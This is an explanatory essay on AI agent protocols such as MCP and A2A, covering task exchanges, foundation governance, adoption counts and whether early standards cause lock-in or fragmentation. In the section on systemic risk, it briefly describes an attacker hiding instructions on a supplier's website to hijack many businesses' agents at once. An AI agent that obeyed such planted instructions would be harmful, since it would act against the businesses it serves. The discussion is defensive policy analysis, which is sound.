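# How Early Agent Interoperability Protocols Could Lock In Cooperation or Fragmentation

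## What agent protocols do, and what lock-in means

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions for a user or an organisation, such as buying goods or delegating a task. An agent protocol is a published set of rules for how agents find, identify and message each other, or for how they use tools. Most current protocols date from late 2024 or later. The two that matter most here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which an agent reaches tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), through which one agent delegates work to another. Anthropic began MCP in 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

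These protocols are young, but companies are already building on them. Choices that a few engineers made in the first two years may last a long time, or they may be easy to replace. Those choices may also affect whether agents from different makers can work together or end up in separate groups. Judging these possibilities requires knowing what an exchange between two agents consists of, what each side can see, and what it would mean for a company to be stuck with a protocol.

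### Why agents need shared rules

Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to work together without custom code for each pair. Before A2A, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), handing work from an agent on one software framework to an agent on another required new integration code for every pairing.

The project has an interest in describing the past that way, but the arithmetic supports it. Each of n systems can connect to n − 1 others, and each connection joins two systems, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible connections. Twenty systems therefore need up to 190 connections. With a shared standard, each system implements the standard once, so 20 systems need only 20 implementations. For 40 systems, the figures are 780 connections and 40 implementations.

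The figure of 190 is a ceiling, and the real saving is smaller. Most pairs of agents will never exchange anything. A restaurant's ordering agent, for example, has no business with a hospital's scheduling agent. Even with a shared standard, each pair of firms still has to settle prices, credentials and who pays when an order goes wrong. The saving is probably largest where firms want to deal with partners they have never met, since hardly anyone would write a connector to get a single quote.

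### One order, step by step

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) uses the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. Suppose it needs forty kilos of tomatoes by Friday morning. The restaurant's agent is the client, and the supplier's agent is the server, or remote agent. The rules below come from version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. By November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026). A change in the last digit does not affect compatibility, so agents on 1.0 and 1.0.1 can work together.

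The restaurant's agent starts by fetching the supplier's Agent Card, the machine-readable file that describes what an A2A agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The card sits at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain, so any client that has the domain can find it. It describes each of the agent's skills, sometimes with sample requests, and lists the addresses at which the agent accepts requests, in order of preference, with the protocol version each one supports. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, remarks that the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents use the list of skills to choose where to send work. The supplier may sign the card cryptographically. A valid signature is evidence of who published the card and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the supplier delivers on time. The protocol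 includes no test of the listed skills.

The next step is authentication. The card lists the login methods that the supplier accepts, such as an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller) or OAuth (a common web standard for giving one program limited access to another). The restaurant has to get its credential outside the protocol, say by opening a trade account. Its agent then attaches the credential to every request, and the supplier's server must check it each time. A2A standardises how an agent presents a credential, but the supplier decides who gets one.

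The client can now send its message, asking for forty kilos to be delivered to this address on Friday. The supplier's agent may answer with a plain message, which is enough for a question like "do you deliver on Sundays?". For anything longer, it opens a task, which has its own identifier and current state. By default, the client's call stays open until the task ends or pauses. This works well for an answer that takes five seconds but, as Ghumare warns, badly for a twenty-minute job. The client can instead ask for an immediate receipt and then check back at intervals, hold a stream open for updates, or register a web address where the supplier's agent can send notifications.

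A task can be in one of eight working states (a ninth, "unspecified", is a placeholder).

| State | What it could mean for the tomatoes | Can the task go on? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's agent has acknowledged the order | Yes |
| Working | It is checking stock and delivery slots | Yes |
| Input required | Paused: the usual variety has run out, and a substitute is on offer | Yes, after an answer |
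| Authorisation required | Paused: the next step needs an approval or a credential | Yes, after the approval |
| Completed | The order is confirmed | No |
| Failed | An error ended the work | No |
| Cancelled | The client called it off in time | No |
| Rejected | The supplier's agent declined the order | No |

In the "input required" pause, the supplier's agent attaches a question to the task, the restaurant's agent replies under the same task identifier, and work resumes. The "authorisation required" pause is for a step that the supplier's agent lacks permission to take. The A2A specification gives the examples of an agent that needs an access token to call another agent and one that needs a human's approval before a destructive action. The restaurant's agent may supply the permission itself or ask a person. If it is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state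 and pass the request upwards, so a chain of paused tasks may form. The permission should then go directly to the agent that asked for it over a separate secure channel, because a credential passed along the chain would be exposed to every agent in between. Once the permission arrives, the supplier's agent may resume work without notifying the restaurant's agent, which could miss the change unless it is monitoring the task.

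A2A allows for human judgement during a task mainly at these pauses, which the remote agent triggers. The client can also intervene by sending a cancel request. The server must then try to cancel the task, but the attempt may fail.

The agent doing the work returns the result as an artifact, which can be a document, an image or structured data. In this case it would be a confirmation with the price and delivery time. The A2A specification separates artifacts from messages, which are for communicating about the work. Some messages may be lost if the client loses its connection, so a client must not rely on them for anything critical. A completed task accepts no further messages. If the restaurant wants fifty kilos after all, its agent opens a new task, and a shared context identifier can link it to the old one.

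### What the client never sees

A2A's designers assumed that an agent would see another agent's replies but not its reasoning, memory or tools, a principle they called opaque execution. The restaurant's agent gets a card, a task identifier, a series of states, some messages and an artifact.

The supplier's agent can do a lot between "submitted" and "completed" that the restaurant's agent cannot see. It may look up what this restaurant paid last time, add ten per cent because the order is urgent, or hand the delivery to a haulier's agent through a second A2A task. The restaurant's agent receives only a quote, and if the quote is high, the restaurant's agent cannot tell from the exchange whether tomatoes are scarce or the supplier charges more for urgent orders.

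This makes commercial sense. Firms that compete or negotiate with each other can do business without giving each other access to their systems, and a supplier can replace the model behind its agent without breaking any customer's software. Jones and Blount argue that the client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and tracking the result.

An agent's reasoning is hidden by default, but its supplier could publish it. A2A also allows extensions, optional additions that an agent's card declares and can even make compulsory, and one of these could carry the disclosure. Under the core rules, however, a client has no way to insist on it. The remote agent also decides which messages go into the task's stored history, so anyone who later tries to reconstruct what happened may find gaps even in the visible part of the exchange.

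### Tools, directories, identity and payment

Before it orders anything, the restaurant's agent has to find out how many tomatoes are left. It can do this through MCP, which governs how an AI application connects to servers that offer tools, data and ready-made prompts. Each tool comes with a description of its inputs and outputs, and the application on the agent's side controls the connection. MCP addresses a problem similar to the one between agents. Ten applications that each need thirty tools require up to 300 custom connectors, but only 40 implementations of a common protocol. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without a common standard, language model providers often had their own formats for calling tools, the owners of data and services had their own interfaces, and developers had to bridge the two. The A2A Protocol announcement calls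 MCP "vertical", from an agent down to its tools, and A2A "horizontal", from one agent to another. The two overlap in practice, because one system can offer both interfaces and a simple A2A skill could also be offered as an MCP tool.

Other layers handle discovery, identity and payment. For discovery, A2A specifies the format and location of the Agent Card but doesn't prescribe a global registry, so organisations use public or private catalogues, or manually entered addresses. For identity, agents use existing web methods, with certificates for servers, logins such as OAuth for clients and digital signatures for cards. For payment, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) structures the checkout, and a companion protocol, AP2, carries verifiable proof that the buyer authorised the purchase.

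A company could be locked in at one layer but not at another. For example, a supplier might be able to replace its messaging protocol in a month but still depend on the only catalogue where restaurants look for suppliers.

### Network effects, lock-in and gateways

A standard has a network effect when each user benefits more as others adopt it. A supplier that publishes an Agent Card gains nothing until a restaurant has an A2A client, then gains a little more with each restaurant that gets one. When twenty firms share a protocol, a newcomer can reach all twenty with one implementation instead of a custom connector for each, and each of the twenty gains a possible partner without doing any work.

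Lock-in is a state in which users keep a standard because switching alone would leave them worse off, even if a better one exists. Suppose someone publishes a protocol that is like A2A but keeps complete records. If all twenty firms prefer it and move together, they all benefit. A firm that moves by itself has the better protocol but no other firm to use it with. So each firm stays, and the fact that they all stay is very little evidence of which protocol they prefer. Economists have a formal model of when users get stuck like this and when they manage to switch.

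To show that a protocol is locked in, one must show that a better alternative exists and that users stay because they would lose too much by switching on their own. Wide use is not enough, because everyone may keep a protocol that is the best available, or one they could easily leave but have not yet had a reason to.

A2A's move from version 0.3 to 1.0 is a small example of switching costs. The protocol's maintainers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and Ghumare writes that almost everything in the guides of 2025, including his own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) date that company's move to 1.0 to August 3, nearly five months after the freeze, and label it a breaking change. A request that doesn't name its version still counts as 0.3, and sample code from the project offers every interface in both versions so that old and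 new clients can each find one they can use.

That is evidence that switching takes work even when a protocol is less than a year old. But it is weak evidence about lock-in, because one project controlled both versions and could tell everybody which came next. The makers of two rival protocols have no common authority to do that. Also, nobody was choosing between A2A and a competitor.

Toolmakers also eased the change by translating between versions. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* describes a compatibility layer that lets agents on version 1.0 work with agents still on 0.3. This is a small example of a gateway, a device or program that lets two incompatible systems exchange something without either changing its standard. Gateways weaken lock-in because a firm that switches alone can keep its old partners, but they usually have drawbacks. A feature that only one side has can't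 be translated, and the A2A specification advises clients that depend on the newest features to avoid automatic fallback to older versions, since they could lose functions without warning.

### Four possible outcomes

Fragmentation is a state in which groups of agents cannot work with agents outside their group, either because the technology prevents it or because they don't have permission. It differs from lock-in, which concerns whether users can leave an arrangement. An industry could be stuck with a protocol that connects everybody, or split among several that any firm could easily drop. The technical and permission obstacles can also occur separately, so there are four possible situations, in which agents face both obstacles, only the technical one, only the permission one, or neither.

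In the simplest case, there is one shared protocol, and its users generally accept each other's requests. The restaurant's agent can fetch a card from any supplier, open an account where it needs one, and ask for a quote. Suppliers still turn away bad credit risks, as they do now.

Alternatively, several protocols remain in use and gateways connect them. The restaurant's agent uses A2A, the supplier's uses another protocol, and a program between them converts the order. Gateways translate between protocols rather than individual agents, so they require far fewer links than custom code would. Four protocols need at most six gateways, even if thousands of agents use them. The drawbacks are that anything the translation drops is lost, and that users depend somewhat on whoever runs the gateway, who may be able to read the traffic or charge for it.

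If nobody builds the gateways, or a protocol's owner blocks them, agents on different protocols cannot communicate. The restaurant then has to run a second agent for suppliers that use the other protocol, phone them, or go without them. Most people picture this kind of separation when they hear the word "fragmentation".

The fourth possibility is that everyone shares one protocol but users refuse each other access. The restaurant's agent fetches the supplier's card and sends a correct message, but the supplier's server returns an error because its owner does not serve clients of that kind. The A2A specification permits this by letting each server authorise requests according to its own policies. A server can leave skills off its public card and show them only to clients that have logged in, and it can reject any client that does not support an extension its card marks as required. A business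 may have good reasons for these restrictions, such as preventing fraud or protecting privacy, or it may want to keep a rival's agents out.

The fourth situation would look the same as the first if we only counted the companies that have adopted A2A or listed the cloud platforms that support it. The remedies also differ, because a gateway can connect two unconnected protocols but can't help a client whose messages already arrive intact and are then refused.

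## Who writes the protocols

Anthropic and Google both gave their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The two firms no longer own the protocols, but ownership is separate from control over the text, and the two projects have very different rules about who may change it.

### From two companies to one foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it spread first. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that OpenAI, a direct competitor, added MCP to its kit for building agents in March 2025 and to ChatGPT's developer mode that September. In July 2025, MCP's maintainers introduced the project's first formal governance model, including a set procedure for proposing changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

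Google gave up ownership of its A2A protocol sooner. Rijo dates the first code in the A2A repository to March 25, 2025, the public announcement to April 9 and the transfer to the Linux Foundation to June. By then, Google counted more than 100 supporting companies. In August 2025, IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presents the merger as a sign that the field was moving towards one standard. The merger removed one competitor, but others remain, including the open-source Agent Network Protocol.

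The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) reports that the new foundation started with MCP, Block's goose (a framework for running agents) and OpenAI's AGENTS.md (a format for giving instructions to coding agents). A2A stayed in the Linux Foundation's general portfolio until August 2026, when it joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. Over those eight months, the new foundation grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*. Forkast notes that the move did not merge the protocols, and each project kept its own technical leadership.

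### Paying, voting and writing

The Agentic AI Foundation's board and technical committee run the foundation and choose which projects to host, but each project controls its own specification. Paying dues to the foundation therefore does not buy a vote on what A2A or MCP contains.

| Body | What it decides | Who sits on it | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's Governing Board | Strategy, budget, final approval of new projects | One person from each of eight Platinum members, plus a shared seat for Gold members | Members vote |
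| The foundation's Technical Committee | Which projects to recommend to the board | One person from each Platinum member | More than half of all members must agree |
| A2A's Technical Steering Committee | A2A's contents, official extensions, who becomes a maintainer | Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research | Usually a majority of those present |
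| MCP's Core Maintainers | MCP's contents | Eight individuals, two of them Lead Maintainers | A vote, which the Lead Maintainers can veto |

The Agentic AI Foundation charges companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation $350,000 for a Platinum membership, and all eight Platinum places are taken. Gold costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for a shared seat. Silver costs between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on the number of employees. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as Associates, without a vote.

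Even within the foundation, voting power does not closely match what members pay. The foundation announced 18 new Gold members in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and four more in May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). At list prices, those 22 companies owe at least $4.4 million, compared with $2.8 million for the eight Platinum members, yet the Gold members share one board seat and have none on the Technical Committee. Nalley, who chairs the board and works for AWS, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that a Shopify executive took the Gold seat in January.

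Members of A2A's own committee also represent companies, but their seats don't depend on foundation dues. As of March 2026, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gave each of the committee's eight companies one vote and set the quorum at half the members. Four companies can hold a valid meeting, and three of them can carry most decisions. An electronic vote without a meeting requires five. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a seat.

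Under the charter, this line-up is temporary. The committee is supposed to adopt a permanent method of filling its seats, such as elections, 18 months after the project began, though it may choose another date. Counting from the handover in June 2025, that would be December 2026. Until then, the eight companies hold the seats and also write the rules for choosing their successors.

MCP's founders tried to avoid company seats. Their proposal, in the Model Context Protocol project's records, ties membership to individuals to "prevent capture by any single organization". Maintainers who change employers keep their roles. But under the project's current rules, the Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic.

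So no company owns a seat, but the two Lead Maintainers, who make the final decisions on MCP, both work for the company that invented it. There are some checks on their authority. They are expected to explain their reasoning in public, and a change to the governance rules needs the approval of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and of a Linux Foundation entity. The other Core Maintainers include people from Google Cloud, AWS and OpenAI. The licence also lets anyone copy MCP and develop it separately, although a copy would start without the users who make the original worth adopting. Competitors have still contributed to MCP. Its first official extension, released in January 2026, grew partly out of OpenAI's software, and according to Nalley, OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together.

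Companies also fund protocols by paying staff to work on them. According to the Model Context Protocol project (2026), Delimarsky's job at Anthropic covers MCP's specification, developer kits and governance. A firm that can spare an experienced engineer for a year probably influences the text more than one that buys a Gold membership. The foundation does encourage paying members to contribute work too, and Pineda (2026) writes in *A Stronger Voice* of wanting them "holding the pen". In practice, this means chairing working groups and drafting proposals, which the projects don't have to adopt.

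### How a change gets in

Suppose a group of restaurants wants suppliers' agents to disclose any surcharge for urgent orders. A2A Protocol's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* lets the restaurants write and publish an extension without asking anyone. To make it official, they must first post a proposal explaining why the core protocol can't already do the job, then persuade an A2A maintainer to sponsor it. The sponsor opens an experimental repository for the work.

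Next they need at least one implementation good enough for production, documentation, signs of interest from other users, and people who will commit to maintaining the extension. The steering committee votes only after these requirements are met. If the extension passes, A2A's developer kits must still leave it switched off by default, and each kit's maintainers may decide not to support it. Making disclosure part of the core protocol would take another vote.

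MCP's process starts similarly. Anyone can submit a proposal on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and look for a maintainer to sponsor it. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals, and their decisions are subject to the veto.

Outsiders can therefore take part in nearly everything except the final decisions. A restaurant with thirty employees could join the Agentic AI Foundation for $10,000, which is a lot to pay for a place in a working group. Mistral AI, the French model developer, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, are Silver members and have no guaranteed board seat. Huawei is a Gold member and uses A2A across its phone platform, but it has no seat on A2A's committee. No consumer group, trade union or public body has a seat on that committee either. This probably matters little for choosing a data format,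 but it matters more for a rule such as compulsory disclosure, where the companies selling agents would bear the cost and their customers' customers would get much of the benefit.

### What the adoption figures count

Most official figures for A2A count supporters. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 organisations in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier, and over 22,000 stars on GitHub. Lossless Group found 166 names on the project's partner list. Being listed shows that an organisation is willing to support A2A in public, and a star is roughly a bookmark. Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* lists consulting firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among the launch partners. Consulting firms can back a protocol without running any agents on it.

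Support from Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms is more substantial, because it lets customers run A2A agents without building the infrastructure themselves. But it doesn't show how many customers run them.

Published Agent Cards are a closer measure of actual use. APIs.io, a directory of programming interfaces, checks which of its listed providers serve a card at the standard address. In September 2026, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* counted 421 providers, of which 258 (61%) conformed to version 1.0. The directory describes most published cards as "not actually A2A", which doesn't fit its tally. The count excludes agents in companies' private catalogues and may include cards that no client has ever used.

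According to an image caption in Rijo's article, however, only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption doesn't identify the firms, which could be model developers or advertising companies, or define "use", which could mean anything from publishing a card to handling customers' orders. The figure is a reason to doubt the partner counts, but it can't support an adoption rate of 23%.

MCP's numbers are far larger but also hard to interpret. Particle.news' *MCP Cements Its Lead as the Agent‑to‑Tool Standard* reports roughly 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits in March 2026 and more than 5,800 public servers. Automated systems often download a kit again each time they rebuild a program, so one busy company can account for thousands of downloads. Dubach looked for the source of a popular claim that MCP makes deploying agents 40–60% faster and found no survey, case study or named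 company behind it.

The most useful number for judging lock-in would be how many tasks agents complete for other companies' agents, but the Linux Foundation's announcement doesn't include it. Some large firms clearly use A2A in production, but the available counts are little help in judging how much business would stop if it disappeared.

### Who gets found

A valid Agent Card is of little use to a tomato supplier if no restaurant's agent finds it, and A2A doesn't provide a global registry. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), launched in the summer of 2026, is one attempt to fill this gap. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) reports that ARD's authors come from Microsoft, Google and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Cisco, Nvidia, Salesforce and several other companies contributed.

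Branscombe points out that control over how agents find services can also influence which services they find. The internet's domain name system is only a limited guide here, because it takes an exact name and returns an address, without favouring one tomato supplier over another. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang et al., 2025) argues that finding agents is more like using a search engine, since the system has to interpret a request and rank the agents that might meet it. If the restaurant's agent asks for forty kilos by Friday and contacts only the first five results, the sixth supplier misses the order without knowing about it.

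A shared discovery protocol could reduce this problem. If every directory accepts the same kind of listing, a supplier can easily appear in many of them, and a restaurant can change directories when the results are poor. But a common format for listings doesn't determine how a directory ranks them, and a directory that most restaurants already use would be hard to avoid. Large software vendors know a lot about building directories, as Branscombe notes, but they also have a stake in how these directories work. Some of the people who wrote ARD work for companies that sell agents.

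The choice of discovery method is still open. The Agentic AI Foundation lists ARD as one of several approaches, alongside AI Catalog, AGNTCY (a project started at Cisco), the domain name system and A2A. A2A's April 2026 roadmap included consolidating the work on registries. The choice may matter more to small suppliers than the message format does, because a gateway can translate a message but can't send it to a supplier the client has never found.

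### Governments and the older standards bodies

The US government is supporting industry's work on protocols instead of writing its own. NIST, the US standards agency, began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims: to help industry develop standards and keep the US in the lead in international standards bodies, to foster open-source protocols, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. The initiative opened with consultations on agent security, with comments due by March 9, and on identity and authorisation, with comments due by April 2. Listening sessions on barriers to adoption were to start in April. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary, so it affects A2A and MCP mainly if companies, government buyers or lawmakers adopt it.

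The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, already shapes agent protocols because they reuse its work. The fixed address of an Agent Card follows an IETF standard, and so does the way MCP ties a login token to the service it is meant for. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises web technology, but its community groups can work on a subject without producing an official standard. W3C's *Charter — AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group (v1.0)* (2026) states that the group's work does not commit the consortium or its members to an official standard. The group relies on the Agentic AI Foundation to host its reference implementation.

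Chinese organisations take part in the American-led projects and also study alternatives. Huawei belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose members met in Shanghai in September 2026. Du and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, compare A2A with the Agent Network Protocol, which lets agents find each other and negotiate how they will communicate. In 2025 they considered both protocols immature and warned that competing designs were duplicating work and cutting systems off from each other. Huawei's adoption of A2A is some evidence against a clean split between Chinese and American protocols, but we can't infer from one company's decision what Chinese standards bodies will require.

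### What companies may leave out

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that companies will build most of what agents need because it makes their products worth more. Developers will build spending limits and undo functions because customers want agents they can control, and shared protocols because customers want agents that can deal with other agents and websites.

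Systemic risk is different, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on everybody else. Chan imagines several businesses that manage their stock with the same company's agent. An attacker hides instructions on one supplier's website and hijacks all the businesses' agents at once. Useful defences would include pooling anonymised data across companies to spot such failures early, and "circuit breakers" that restrict agents in an emergency. Each company would pay for these defences while much of the benefit went to others, and competitors may not want to share data. In finance, Chan notes, US regulators standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash, and the US created a council to monitor system-wide risks only after the 2008 crisis.

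The first half of the argument has held up well. Companies started both main protocols, competitors adopted them, and IBM gave up its own. Chan also thought the IETF and W3C could be well placed to standardise how agents communicate. So far, an industry foundation has taken most of that role. Its paid membership tiers give large companies a more secure position than they would have at the IETF, where individuals take part without paying for membership.

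The evidence on systemic risk is mixed. By February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation had set up seven working groups, including ones on security, observability, and governance and risk, more than one would expect from a strict reading of Chan's argument. But A2A's April 2026 roadmap listed an interoperability specification, registries, testing tools and best practices for security and deployment, none of which would pool data on failures or stop agents across several companies. This supports Chan only modestly, because cloud providers or regulators could also provide such defences, and the protocol is young.

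Chan recommends that governments mostly monitor for now and step in if problems appear. Governments may lack the skills to build this infrastructure, and users may distrust what governments build. The risk of waiting depends on lock-in. Waiting does little harm if companies can still add a circuit breaker to a widely used protocol after the first serious failure, but it could do great harm if thousands of firms would have to change their systems together. Monitoring needs better data than partner lists and download counts, because a regulator that doesn't know how many companies depend on the same agents can't judge how far a failure would spread.

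## Three views of what early protocols will do

Writers on agents disagree about what early protocols will do and whether companies will still be able to change them after a serious failure. Some expect an early open standard to keep markets open and make agents accountable. Others fear that it will preserve early mistakes and spread failures from one company to the next. Still others think that message formats hardly matter, because capable agents can translate between them, and that power lies with whoever controls identity, discovery and access.

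### The case for an early open standard

A company that builds on another firm's private protocol has to adjust whenever the owner drops a feature or delays a release. The Agentic AI Foundation gives this as a reason for neutral governance, and argues that direct competitors can all support A2A only because none of them controls it. One of its examples is WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, which is adopting A2A so that assistants from Huawei and other phone makers can start messages and calls. Without a common protocol, Tencent would need a separate arrangement with each phone maker, and might deal only with the largest.

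Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, apply similar reasoning to AI applications. They observe that leading models were becoming more alike, so a better model no longer kept customers for long. Companies therefore compete for context, which is what an assistant knows about a user and the user's projects. More context produces better answers, better answers attract more users, and more users supply more context. Anyone who leaves has to start again with an assistant that knows nothing about them.

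Suppose a restaurant's assistant has two years of notes on which suppliers deliver late and what they charge. A rival assistant can read those notes on its first day if they are stored in a separate service that offers an MCP server, but not if they exist only in the old assistant's memory. Moure and colleagues conclude that open protocols prevent lock-in, and that software architecture shapes markets more immediately and decisively than policy does.

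The conditions they attach to that conclusion weaken it. MCP gives access only to the data that a service's owner chooses to expose, so they want major platforms to give authorised developers free access to users' data, with the users' consent, much as EU law requires of banks. They also want assistants' memories to be portable, and limits on how companies use the data. They concede that open protocols for the web and email did not stop Google from becoming the dominant provider of browsers and email. On this account, an open protocol makes it easier to leave a provider, but regulators must still do much of the work of keeping the market competitive.

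The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree*, a visual guide from February 2026, makes a separate argument about accountability. It describes agents as a technique, like calculus, rather than a service, like Uber. Anyone with a language model, a simple control loop and a few tools can build one, so a regulator has no single company to control. Protocols may then be the best way to influence agents' behaviour, because they make some kinds of agent easier to build than others.

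*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that shape how agents interact with the world. The paper compares this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer by changing the conditions in which everyone drives, whereas driver training improves the drivers. It lists nine kinds of infrastructure, which serve three functions: attributing actions to someone, shaping interactions, and responding to harm.

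| Function | Infrastructure | What it could do for the tomato order |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Link the supplier's agent to the company that answers for it |
| Attribution | Certification | Back up a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Distinguish this agent from other copies of the same software |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from people's, so that the supplier can shut off one and keep the other |
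| Interaction | Oversight layers | Ask the restaurant's owner before an unusually large order goes out |
| Interaction | Communication between agents | Carry the order and the reply |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Hold the payment until the tomatoes arrive |
| Response | Incident reporting | Let the restaurant's agent report that someone has hijacked the supplier's |
| Response | Rollbacks | Undo a mistaken order for 4,000 kilos |

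A2A mainly provides communication between agents. It also helps with attribution, because a signed Agent Card identifies its publisher, and with oversight, because a task can pause for approval. Most other functions depend on extensions or systems outside the protocol, so a company can fully adopt A2A and still have no way to report an incident or reverse an order.

A common standard supports accountability most strongly by letting agents refuse to deal with unaccountable partners. Web browsers warn people about sites that lack a secure connection, which gives site owners a reason to add one. Chan and colleagues suggest that similar warnings could steer agents away from partners that lack certain safeguards. If enough restaurants' agents bought only from suppliers that a known company answers for, anonymous suppliers would lose business. Restricting an agent's interactions also limits the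 harm it can do.

This works only if many companies recognise the same identifiers and certificates, which is a good reason to agree on them early. The case for hurrying is much weaker for the rest of the list because, as Chan and colleagues note, oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few others adopt them. A restaurant can require its owner's approval for large orders without any supplier having to change anything.

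Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from a badge. A shared format would make unreliable certificates as easy to spread as reliable ones.

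If the case for an early standard is right, companies that use open protocols should be able to change models and suppliers cheaply, and small firms should be able to reach customers without a large partner's help. Investigators should also be able to trace a harmful action to a person or company more often than in closed systems.

### The case for caution

In *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), who work at the French research institute EURECOM and at Ericsson, worry about what they call agentic ossification, in which the industry fixes its ways of handling agents' identity, communication and safety before anyone understands their long-term effects. Companies can cause it by building closed systems, but so can standards bodies that settle on the wrong design too soon. They think a badly timed standard could be as damaging as a proprietary one.

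They trace the danger to a difference in lifespan. Models, prompts and tool interfaces change within days or weeks, while medical devices, vehicles and industrial robots stay in service for years or decades. For example, if the maker of an insulin pump that predicts blood sugar and adjusts the dose builds this year's model interface into the device, later improvements may require recertification. The operator can upgrade some pumps and pay to maintain a mixed fleet, or replace working hardware early. Both are expensive, so the old design may stay in use long after engineers know how to improve it.

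Their example of better timing is QUIC, a protocol for moving data across the internet. Google developed it and used it successfully, but it still needed years of standardisation and significant redesign before it became part of the internet's common infrastructure. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation about two months after announcing it, and the first stable version followed nine months later. That may be fast enough to lock in a mistake, but the speed alone doesn't show that A2A contains one.

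The argument is weaker for agents that exist only as software. A restaurant's ordering agent needs no medical certificate, and its maker can update it overnight. The obstacle is that other companies have to change too. Chan and colleagues, who support shared infrastructure, also warn that a widely adopted protocol with poor security could be hard to abandon. They compare this to the slow adoption of a verifiable version of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks. They propose agreeing on procedures for updates, which doesn't require delaying the standard.

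The other half of the case for caution is that connecting agents lets failures spread between companies, even when the protocol is easy to change. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) points out that an error that would produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can produce a wrong payment or a damaged database in a connected agent, then pass through a chain of services that trust each other. Suppose the restaurant's agent orders 400 kilos of tomatoes instead of 40. The supplier's agent books a larger lorry and buys extra stock from a farm, whose own agent turns away another customer. Every agent after the first has acted correctly on the message it received, whereas a clerk who knew the restaurant might have phoned to check the order.

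In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when such chains grow into whole markets. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another, and "permeability" for how much those markets and the wider economy affect each other. A sandbox economy with no permeability would be safe but useless, since agents could not buy anything that people want. With high permeability, a crisis among agents can quickly become a crisis for people. Their main precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes, apparently because automated trading programs reacted to one another. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless somebody acts to prevent it.

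No single company can choose how permeable the economy will be. In an example with invented numbers, twenty firms can each connect their agents directly to the banking system. Connecting gives a firm a benefit of 5 but adds an expected loss of 0.5 to every one of the twenty firms, including itself, because a failure could spread. Each firm gains 4.5 by connecting, whatever the others do. But if all twenty connect, each has a benefit of 5 and an expected loss of 10, so all are worse off than if none had connected. The example illustrates why Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a result that nobody wants.

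They propose several partial barriers. Agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money. Automated monitors could freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to human experts. Governments could start with supervised trials on a narrow task, such as managing a university campus's energy supply. Riskier sectors could require stronger isolation.

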